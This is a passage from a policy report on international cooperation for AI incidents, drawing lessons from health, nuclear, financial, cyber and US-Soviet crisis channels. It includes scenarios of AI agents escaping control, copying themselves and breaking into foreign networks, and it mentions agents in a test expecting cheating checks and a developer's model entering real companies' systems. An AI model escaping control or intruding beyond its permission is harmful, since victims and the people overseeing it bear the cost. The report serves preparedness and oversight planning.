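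AI has no regular international exercise comparable to ConvEx-3. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies, then used them to write a guide to voluntary information sharing. National AI institutes have tested models together, but in those sessions they practised evaluating models rather than responding to an emergency.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

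Governments can also assess readiness by scoring a country's laws, laboratories and plans. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 did this for 195 countries, a few months before the pandemic. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both then recorded very high COVID-19 deaths. Several early studies found either no useful relationship between such scores and outcomes, or more recorded deaths per person in countries with higher scores.

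The largest early comparison, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators in *The Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths. Trust was a better predictor. The researchers estimated that if people everywhere had trusted one another as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40 per cent fewer infections, assuming trust was the cause.

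Other researchers think such comparisons are unfair to the scores. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations and count deaths more completely. An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a high-scoring country, 20 per cent of infected people are over 65, and the disease kills 5 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of younger infected people. In a low-scoring country, it kills 6 per cent and 0.2 per cent, but only 4 per cent of infected people are over 65, and the authorities record half of the deaths.

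| | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths per 1,000 infections | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Recorded deaths per 1,000 infections | 10.8 | 2.2 |

The high-scoring country appears to have done five times worse, although an infected person of any age was safer there.

In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and adjusting for the age of each population. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower mortality, though the United States still did much worse than its first place suggested. Several of the researchers had worked on the index. Estimates of excess deaths are uncertain in countries that don't register every death, and those countries often have low scores. The method is a fairer test of the scores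 than comparing recorded deaths, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the *Lancet* researchers had also adjusted for age and corrected for missing data.

The scores probably measure something real, but they are poor forecasts for a particular country. A country can have a laboratory and a government that doesn't act on its results, and it is hard to score whether people will follow official advice. A score for AI preparedness that counted filed plans and named contact points would have the same weakness, so it would be safer to judge readiness by what people do in a drill.

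### Measuring an AI drill

A useful drill for AI could reuse the example from the beginning of this section, in which the agent's developer, cloud provider and victim are in three countries. The organisers would place harmless programs on real but isolated machines to stand in for copies of the agent. They would plant log entries for investigators to find, and delete or alter a few others. They could then time the participants and compare the participants' conclusions with what had happened.

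| Measure | How to measure it | Likely cause of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From the first notice until a person who has read it replies | An unstaffed contact point or a wrong address |
| Time to reach a decision-maker | From the acknowledgement until someone who can order a shutdown joins the response | The contact point has no authority and no route to those who do |
| Time to a shared assessment | From the first notice until all parties separately give the same correct answers to a few factual questions | Different terms, incompatible formats or withheld information |
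| Time to containment | From the first notice until the parties have isolated every planted copy | No agreement on who searches where |
| Records preserved | Share of the planted log entries that investigators can recover | Shutdown before copying, or routine deletion |
| Victims warned | Share of affected organisations that know what to do within 24 hours | No list of contacts, or a warning that is too vague |
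| Time to stand down | From the isolation of the last copy until all parties agree to end the response | No agreed condition for ending it |

The shared assessment is the hardest to measure, because people can agree to a summary that each of them understands differently. So the organisers should ask each party separately which system is involved, whether any copy is still running, which organisations it has entered and what that party will do next. If the developer's government answers that no copy is running while the Irish authority lists two machines, the organisers keep the clock running.

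Participants should also record where each answer came from. In the OpenAI test that Simon describes, many agents believed that a grader would inspect their records for cheating. They repeated this to one another, and some signed their messages cryptographically, but this didn't make the claim true. Officials can make the same mistake. If five governments say that an agent has stopped, but all of them heard it from the developer, they have only one piece of evidence.

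A drill that everyone expects mainly tests how well people prepared for it, so some should begin without warning, at night or on a public holiday in one of the countries. The first message must clearly mark the drill as an exercise, to avoid repeating the confusion over Krško. Some drill scenarios should turn out to be false alarms, because people will be reluctant to use a system that can't stand down quickly.

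One test in which all 20 contact points answer within the hour is only weak evidence that they are reliable, because contact points that each fail 14 per cent of the time would still all answer in time in about one test in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Short, frequent tests would give better figures than one large exercise every few years, and they cost little. The organisers could publish the combined response times but give each country its own results in private, since attackers could use a public list of slow contact points to choose targets.

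## Setting up a standing forum

Governments usually rely on a standing forum to run drills, correct the list of contact points and find out why a country answered late. They often give the same forum many other tasks. For dangerous incidents, the four most important jobs are passing on live information, reviewing members' performance, settling technical questions and making political decisions. One body rarely does all four well, because they need different people and rules.

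Suppose a duty officer has lost track of a copy of a dangerous AI agent and ought to tell other countries at once. If the officials who receive the message will also assess the country's performance next month, the officer has a reason to wait in case the copy turns up. Engineers may need several days to work out whether the copy can spread by itself, and they will do this better if they don't have to defend their governments. Only ministers can decide whether to demand that a foreign company close a data centre, but they can't staff an emergency phone line overnight.

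### Choices for each job

| Job | Members | Confidentiality | Secretariat | Frequency | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live information | Duty officers of governments, developers and cloud providers | Strict, with a label on each message | A desk staffed day and night | Continuous | To forward a notice and chase an acknowledgement |
| Performance review | Every state that has accepted the duties | Closed discussion, published findings | A small permanent staff that keeps the records | Yearly, and after each serious incident | To require a written answer and name those who give none |
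| Technical questions | Experts chosen for what they know | Open methods, restricted details | Researchers who collect evidence | Regular reports, with urgent ones on request | To publish findings, including dissent |
| Political decisions | Governments | Private talks, published decisions | Officials who prepare the papers | Yearly, with emergency sessions | To change the rules and commit money |

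Staff on duty day and night are the biggest expense in sharing live information. A week has 168 hours, so one desk takes about five people on 35-hour weeks, plus more to cover illness and holidays. Members can save money by taking turns to cover the desk from their existing emergency centres, but messages can get lost at each handover. They must also choose between a long mailing list, which reaches more of the potential victims, and a short one, which is less likely to leak. Keeping technical details out of the first notice, as the model form above does, avoids most of this trade-off.

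Other members or independent inspectors can review a member's performance. Officials accept criticism more readily from colleagues who will face the same questions, but those colleagues may be lenient with one another. Publishing the findings puts pressure on poor performers but tempts everyone to write blandly. For technical questions, the main choice is whether the experts represent their governments or only themselves. Government representatives can often see secret evidence, while independent experts are easier to believe. In the political forum, a consensus rule keeps powerful states participating but gives each of them a veto.

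### Nuclear safety: review by peers

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers nuclear power plants. It has no inspectors. Instead, every three years, each party writes a report on its own safety record, and the other parties send written questions. The party answers them, then presents its report in Vienna to a group that includes both parties with large nuclear programmes and parties with none. The group agrees by consensus on a review listing the party's strengths and problems.

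According to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 87 of the 98 parties, or 89 per cent, attended the April 2026 meeting in Vienna. The share was the same in 2023, when a record 81 of 91 parties took part, according to the yearbook entry *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. In 2026 the parties sent 5,481 written questions and answered 96 per cent of them on time. But 13 parties filed no report, 33 asked no written questions, and eight attended without giving their presentation. The presidents of the two previous meetings had also complained of partial compliance.

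The 13 countries that filed no report have no nuclear power plants. Not filing reduced what they could learn, but it probably did little to hide dangerous reactors. China and Mexico are more worrying. China has one of the largest reactor fleets and filed late, while Mexico runs two reactors and asked no written questions.

Candour is harder to measure. The groups recorded 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, against 207 areas of good performance and 22 good practices. Criticism and praise were therefore about equal, which suggests the reviews were not pure flattery. But a challenge can be as mild as noting an ageing workforce, and the country under review helps agree the wording. The groups also judged differently, despite checklists meant to make them consistent. Only 12 national reports were on the IAEA's public website when the meeting took place. The others are published 90 days later unless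 the country objects. This privacy may encourage frank discussion, but outsiders have to rely on the participants' own accounts of how frank it was.

The war in Ukraine tested whether a technical forum can keep working through a political conflict. At the tenth review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, one party said it could only partially meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant prevented Ukrainian regulators from doing their work. According to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an account by the French regulator ASNR, much of the debate on the meeting's summary concerned Ukraine, but the parties still reached consensus. They moved the competing statements on the plant to a separate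 report by the president. An AI forum could do the same when its members agree on what an agent did but not on which government to blame.

The timetable would be too slow for AI. National reports were due seven months before the 2026 meeting, and the next meeting is in April 2029. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory a week after one meeting, the parties would discuss it three years later, when the developer had probably replaced the model several times.

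### Health: a new committee and the American withdrawal

Until recently, countries reviewed the health regulations mainly at the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting, where they had only a few hours for the task. The 2024 amendments created a committee of the parties that must meet at least every two years. It may help countries learn from one another and must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner, so it cannot punish a government that hides an outbreak. The committee is a compromise between the United States and the EU, which had wanted a body with more power to examine compliance, and African states, which had proposed a more political one.

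The committee's first meeting was due to start on 31 August 2026. Six weeks earlier, no draft of its terms of reference was available, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Later drafts would have the committee's chair and vice-chair choose a subcommittee of experts from WHO's existing lists, with help from WHO staff. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, object that this leaves governments almost no say in who advises them. They also complain that the drafts cover what states and transport companies do but omit WHO's own responsibilities, such as assessing whether countries can get medicines during an emergency.

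The first complaint is the weaker one, since a few officers can choose experts faster than some 180 governments can, and the committee could still reject the experts' advice. The second is stronger because WHO itself carries out part of an emergency response, and a review that leaves out this work will miss some of the reasons for failure. An AI forum would have the same gap if it reviewed governments but did not check whether its own alert desk had passed on a message.

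The United States announced in January 2026 that it had left WHO. It had stopped its funding and withdrawn all its staff, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) argues that the departure has no legal effect yet. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current financial year. It owed at least 133 million dollars. The legal argument is persuasive, but, as Just Security concedes, it doesn't bring American officials back into WHO's work.

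With the US withdrawal, WHO loses a member that had given it between 163 million and 816 million dollars a year over the previous decade, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. The United States also leaves the network that shares influenza samples for the yearly vaccine, as CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports. It would presumably have had no seat on the new committee even as a paying member of WHO, because it rejected the amendments that created the committee. The European Commission lists five EU countries that had also rejected them, though the Netherlands, Austria and the Czech Republic said only that they had not finished their domestic procedures in time.

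States that rejected the amendments are still bound by the older text, including its duty to notify. This separation of alerts from politics is worth copying. An AI agreement could keep a state on the list for urgent warnings even if it stops attending meetings or paying dues, because its computers remain connected to everyone else's. The agreement could also make it easy to return, as WHO did after Soviet-bloc countries walked out around 1950. WHO treated them as inactive members and later let them come back for a fraction of their unpaid dues.

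### Finance: a small club with working groups

The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, after the global financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and territories, along with EU institutions, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the bodies that write financial standards. It has a permanent staff in Basel. Its charter creates no legal obligations and its members decide by consensus, but they can usually carry out at home what they have agreed. Members also review one another, and the board publishes the reviews. In 2011 it publicly named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative on financial standards, but neither was a member, so this is little evidence of whether the board would name one.

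The Financial Stability Board separates its jobs better than most forums. It and the IMF privately brief ministers on possible financial threats. A crisis management group for each global bank, made up of authorities from the bank's home country and the main countries where it operates, plans for that bank's failure. Governments could form a similar group for each frontier AI developer. The developer's home government, the cloud providers' governments and the countries that rely most on its models could then agree in advance how to handle a shutdown.

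Such groups can leave out the countries with the most to lose. A branch that is a minor part of a global bank may hold a large share of a small country's deposits, yet that country's supervisor may have no seat. The board consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups, but this is a poor substitute for direct contact when a bank is failing. In an emergency, central banks call one another directly rather than going through the board. In 2025 the board published a common format for reporting operational incidents, so that a bank with branches in several countries can report a failure the same way in each.

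### Cyber security: the technicians' network

In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers, and the people repairing them had no reliable way to reach one another. Two years later, computer security response teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). More than 700 teams from governments, companies and universities now belong to it, and existing members vouch for new ones. FIRST leaves incident handling to its members. A team that spots an attack looks up its counterpart and contacts it directly, without going through diplomats.

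Members mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. Red information is for the named recipients only. Amber information may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, and a stricter version of amber excludes the clients. Green information may circulate within the wider security community, and clear information may be shared with anyone. The labels have no legal force, but members will soon stop sending messages to a team that ignores them.

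For live information about AI incidents, FIRST is the best model among these forums, because the companies that hold the evidence belong to it alongside governments. However, no member has to warn another, and admission by vouching favours teams that already know a member. A small state without a response team has nobody to put forward. Politics also affects membership. FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. If an attack passes through those countries, the remaining members have lost the contacts they would need to trace it.

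### Cyber security: the diplomats' forum

The UN's Global Mechanism on cyber security replaced a series of temporary bodies. EU Cyber Direct counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two of a working group open to all states. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society organisation, the new forum runs in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases followed by a review conference. El Salvador chairs the forum for the first two years. Each year, delegates hold one week of general debate and one week of thematic discussion. The first general session took place in July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first thematic week for 7 to 11 December.

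The two thematic groups of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security are meant to separate technical work from politics. In the earlier working group, long national statements left little time for technical detail, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. One group deals with security problems and the other with helping countries build skills, though a fund to pay for that help remained unsettled. Companies and civil society speak in a separate session, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows.

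Every decision of the UN Global Mechanism requires consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that in July Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and for improvements to the directory of contact points. The treaty proposal could occupy diplomats for years. Improving the directory is a more modest goal, but one government can block it to gain something on the treaty. Two technicians can still use the existing directory while the diplomats are deadlocked, and because the forum meets for only two weeks a year, it could not carry an urgent warning any other way.

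### Today's AI forums

AI already has many forums, and most of them do technical or political work.

| Forum | Who belongs | What they share | Secretariat | Could it pass on an urgent alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Public institutes or offices; ten founding members, including the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China | Methods and results of model tests | None of its own; the British institute coordinates | Only informally, between people who know one another |
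| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assessments of published evidence | UN staff | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and others taking part | Policies and experience | UN staff | No |
| OECD incident work | OECD members and partner countries; anyone can read the database | Incidents found in news reports, and a common format for describing them | OECD staff in Paris | No |
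| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Public reports on how they manage risks | OECD staff | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | A small staff | Between its members; it has no duty to tell governments |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary promises | None that lasts; each host organises its own | No |

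The network of institutes comes closest to a technical forum between governments. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its work, since members compare tests and have run several jointly. The Australian case suggests that the network is not a natural route for warnings. Australia and the United States both belonged to it, yet Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach only nine days after OpenAI's email reached a public inbox. The two institutes had no duty to exchange such news, and the American one may not have known about the breach.

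The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue together in August 2025. The panel summarises evidence each year without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity, so they can still do good work without American approval, but they will struggle to get unpublished evidence from American laboratories. The dialogue meets once a year, so it can do no more than discuss an incident long after it happens.

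The OECD's database is useful for studying trends, but it relies on news reports, so it can't include an incident before the press covers it. Under the G7 framework, companies report how they manage risk in general, and about 20 of them filed the first reports in 2025. Neither provides immediate warning that an AI agent has escaped human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement covers live information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. If one member discovers a way around its safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals try it on their models. But governments are not members, and neither are victims such as a hospital whose network an AI agent has entered.

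The AI summits draw the highest-ranking participants but have the least continuity. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a statement on AI risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). India hosted the next summit a year later. Each host picks the theme, and attention has moved from safety towards economic opportunity. Leaders who meet at a summit can settle a question that has blocked their officials for months, but there is no office to contact between summits.

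None of these forums reviews how governments handle AI incidents, and none has a staffed desk for passing warnings between states. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is separate from these forums and doesn't serve other states.

### A few capable states or everyone

Many governments and researchers would start with a small group. Only a few states can examine a frontier model closely or order its developer to stop it. The duty officers of ten members can all get to know one another, because ten members form only 45 pairs, compared with 18,528 for the UN's 193 members. Governments also share secret evidence more readily when few others will see it. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a Paris Peace Forum report on lessons from cyber policy, calls global governance "costly and slow" and unsuitable where a quick response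 is essential. A small group can also grow, as the Financial Stability Board's predecessor did. It began in 1999 with the G7, and governments brought in the large emerging economies ten years later.

The first argument for a universal body is that an agent can break into a computer in any country, and the victims with the fewest security staff most need a warning. Victims may also hold the first evidence, as Hugging Face did when it found its own breach. Wide membership is even more important for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them, as Özcan and colleagues note. Governments are also more likely to follow rules that they helped to write. The nuclear convention shows that important states can still take part when membership is universal, though the timetable is already congested, according to the convention's summary.

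Much of this dispute arises because different jobs call for different members. A few governments with the right powers should lead the containment of a particular model and see the details of how it escaped. An alert without those details can go to all 193 states with almost no extra effort, and the intended recipients should help review whether it arrived. The small group would need a binding duty to pass warnings to other states, or its members will be tempted to withhold them.

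A small forum would also need to include China, whose developers build some of the world's most capable models. But a group with both China and the United States in it would lose some of the trust that lets small groups act quickly, so keeping the forum small would help less than it first appears. The network of institutes has avoided this problem by leaving China out.

### Companies inside or outside

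Developers hold most of the evidence, so a forum of governments alone would have to ask them for almost every fact and wait for an official to relay the answer. FIRST has had company teams as members for more than three decades. Companies can also warn people diplomats would never think of calling, such as the maintainers of widely used free software. Rice and Lindsey Curtet list the growing role of non-governmental groups as one of the achievements of cyber policy. Microsoft and two security firms helped pay for their report, so its support for company participation is unsurprising, but it also favours mandatory reporting, which many companies would rather avoid.

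However, companies have a stake in nearly every decision the forum would make. They would help judge whether their own incidents were serious, and they could use what they learned about a rival's weaknesses. Officials would speak less openly about intelligence or possible penalties with a developer in the room. Large firms can also send specialists to every meeting, while a small ministry sends one person who covers five other subjects. Within a few years, the forum's officials might come to see incidents largely as the developers do.

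After Google's model entered three real companies' systems, only Google and its contractor could quickly explain what it had done, so any useful alert would have needed their help. But Google saw no need to announce the episode, and if it had had a vote on which incidents to review, it would presumably have voted against reviewing this one.

Developers and cloud providers should therefore be on the alert network, with a duty to answer, and give evidence to the technical experts. In a performance review, they should be able to correct factual errors in a draft but have no say in its conclusions. Political decisions should stay with governments and the EU. An AI forum would have to write the EU into its rules, because the AI Office in Brussels already receives incident reports from developers. The health regulations admit only states as parties, which is why the EU had to ask for observer status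 on a committee whose decisions affect its own laws.

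## Warning channels between rival powers

Even in a forum that included both the United States and China, either would find it awkward to admit a dangerous mistake to the other. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers see an intruder with American IP addresses moving through equipment that an enemy would want to disable at the start of a war, and they can't tell whether anybody sent it. A full explanation from Washington would reveal what an unreleased model can do, and asking about the intrusion would reveal which intrusions Beijing can detect, so neither government would want dozens of others to follow the conversation.

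Rival powers need a procedure for clearing up questions about an incident that works with very little trust, whereas allies can usually rely on officials who already know and trust one another. The United States and the Soviet Union set up several such procedures for nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1988, most of which filled a gap left by an earlier one.

### The US-Soviet agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters through embassies and telegraph offices. US officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct hotline. It used teleprinters because a written message leaves a record and gives translators and leaders time to think. Operators on both sides sent test messages around the clock so they would notice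 a fault within hours.

The hotline first proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers who saw the planes take off would have had to guess their purpose. But the 1963 agreement only set up the line and did not require either leader to use it.

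The accident agreement of September 1971 added a duty for each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each side must also notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference with those systems, that could create such a risk. This second duty falls on the side that sees something alarming, which may not know the cause. In the power grid example, it would require China to tell the United States what was happening before deciding how to retaliate.

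The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 covered everyday encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, which followed one another closely. In May 1967, the destroyer USS *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement does not ban spying, but ships that shadow others must keep a safe distance, and crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. The navies also agreed on signals that let a captain announce, for example, that aircraft were about to take off.

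Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents, usually without publicity, and kept meeting during the tense early 1980s. According to commonly cited US Navy figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s, although the Soviet navy had grown. The agreement probably contributed to the decline, but relations had also improved in the 1970s, and each navy decided for itself what to count as serious. The rules did not help when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail there.

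The hotline was for leaders, so naval officers could not use it to pass on routine notices. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year. Staff are on duty day and night and exchange messages in fixed formats. Each field has an agreed meaning, so notices need little translation and are unlikely to be read as threats.

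The launch agreement of May 1988 requires each side to notify the other through the centres at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. A radar crew that sees the missile rise can then compare it with the notice. The agreement doesn't restrict testing, and the notice reveals little that the other side's satellites and radars wouldn't detect anyway.

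### What remained after New START

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, greatly increased the number of messages between the centres. Each side notified the other when, for example, it moved missiles between bases or took a bomber out of service. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the treaty's first 12 years, or between five and six a day. This gave the staff constant practice and would have made a missing or unusual message easy to notice.

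Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stopped sending the treaty's notifications. The United States stopped sending most of its own that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks in November, more than nine months after the treaty expired.

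The older arrangements did not depend on New START. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement, and the hotline, the accident agreement and the rules for ships also have their own legal basis. The centres still provide a 24-hour line, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), an assessment for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. An AI channel would similarly be safer under its own short agreement than as one chapter of a broad deal on chips, trade and military AI, because a dispute over any of these could end the whole deal.

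### Warnings that failed

#### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, as planned. Some specialists on Russia's nuclear forces doubt that the country came close to a nuclear launch. They may be right, since an attacker would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with a single missile.

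In December 1994, about five weeks before the launch, Norway had notified Russia and other countries. The notice reached Russian officials but not the radar crews. Norway had sent the notice and Russia had received it, so both could believe the procedure had worked.

An AI channel could fail in the same way if a notice reaches a foreign ministry but not the power company engineers who are trying to identify the intruder. The distribution list therefore has to include the people who monitor the networks. Drill organisers should ask those engineers whether they have heard of the incident, rather than asking the ministry whether it passed on the message.

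Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to build a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would compare data on launches. The centre never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability. Governments that announce an AI channel before agreeing how to run it could face the same problem.

#### Calls to China in 2001 and 2023

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not answer or return the US embassy's calls for many hours.

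In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China called it a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course, while the United States called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down on 4 February. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who declined. China's defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

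By 2023 the two countries had a telephone link between their defence ministries, so the refusal that year was a decision rather than a technical fault. The silence in 2001 is harder to explain. Officials may not have been allowed to speak before their leaders agreed on a position, or they may have been waiting for a reliable account from Hainan. Some Chinese strategists also object to crisis hotlines in principle, arguing that a reliable one makes American surveillance near China's coast less risky and so encourages more of it.

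A government can send a written notice even when the other side is unwilling to talk by telephone, as long as the other side has agreed to keep its receiving equipment on and read incoming messages. Governments could also separate acknowledging a message from answering it. A duty officer would confirm receipt within minutes, without committing the government to anything, and the leaders could take longer to reply.

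The balloon incident also shows why early notice matters. China explained the balloon publicly only after people in Montana had seen it, so the explanation sounded like an excuse. If China had reported a stray balloon before it reached American airspace, its account would have been easier to believe, though the United States might still have shot the balloon down.

#### The cyber line in 2016

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for questions about cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the centers to warn Moscow against interfering. In its message, the administration stated that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace.

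The warning's effect is unclear. American officials reported no successful attack on the counting of votes, but WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen. The United States had publicly accused Russia more than three weeks earlier, so the message did not clear up a misunderstanding. Sending it through the nuclear centres may have made it look more serious. But if governments regularly send accusations over a technical line, its staff will have to show every message to a lawyer or a minister before replying, which will slow the line during real accidents. An AI channel could reserve its formats for facts and questions and leave threats and protests to ambassadors.

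### The US-China AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI and trade in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington a few days later, from 23 to 25 September, and at its end both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

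| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

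The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's text does not use it. The two texts probably cover the same systems, but in a dispute, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure by a modest model could say that the model was not a superintelligence. A one-line definition of the systems covered would prevent this.

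Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or requires a government to use the channel. In this respect the agreement resembles the 1963 hotline more than the 1971 accident agreement.

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

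The two militaries may get a separate arrangement. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese analyst Wang Zichen told the network that this emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders. But a military line and an AI line will overlap. If a company's agent entered a navy's computers, the office running each line might assume that the other was handling it. Each office should therefore automatically send the other a copy of any notice it receives about such an incident.

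### The November talks

Bessent had said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, and discussed AI. It is unclear whether the officials who would run the dialogue also held their own session that month, or whether the two governments count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

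The meeting's known results concern principles. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is equally hard to verify.

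Trump told NBC that both leaders also wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The channel could become part of that plan, but as of early December there was no public sign that it had opened.

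The two governments also disagree about global AI rules. Trump opposed them at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This dispute needn't delay the incident line, because two offices can exchange warnings without agreeing on how the rest of the world should regulate AI.

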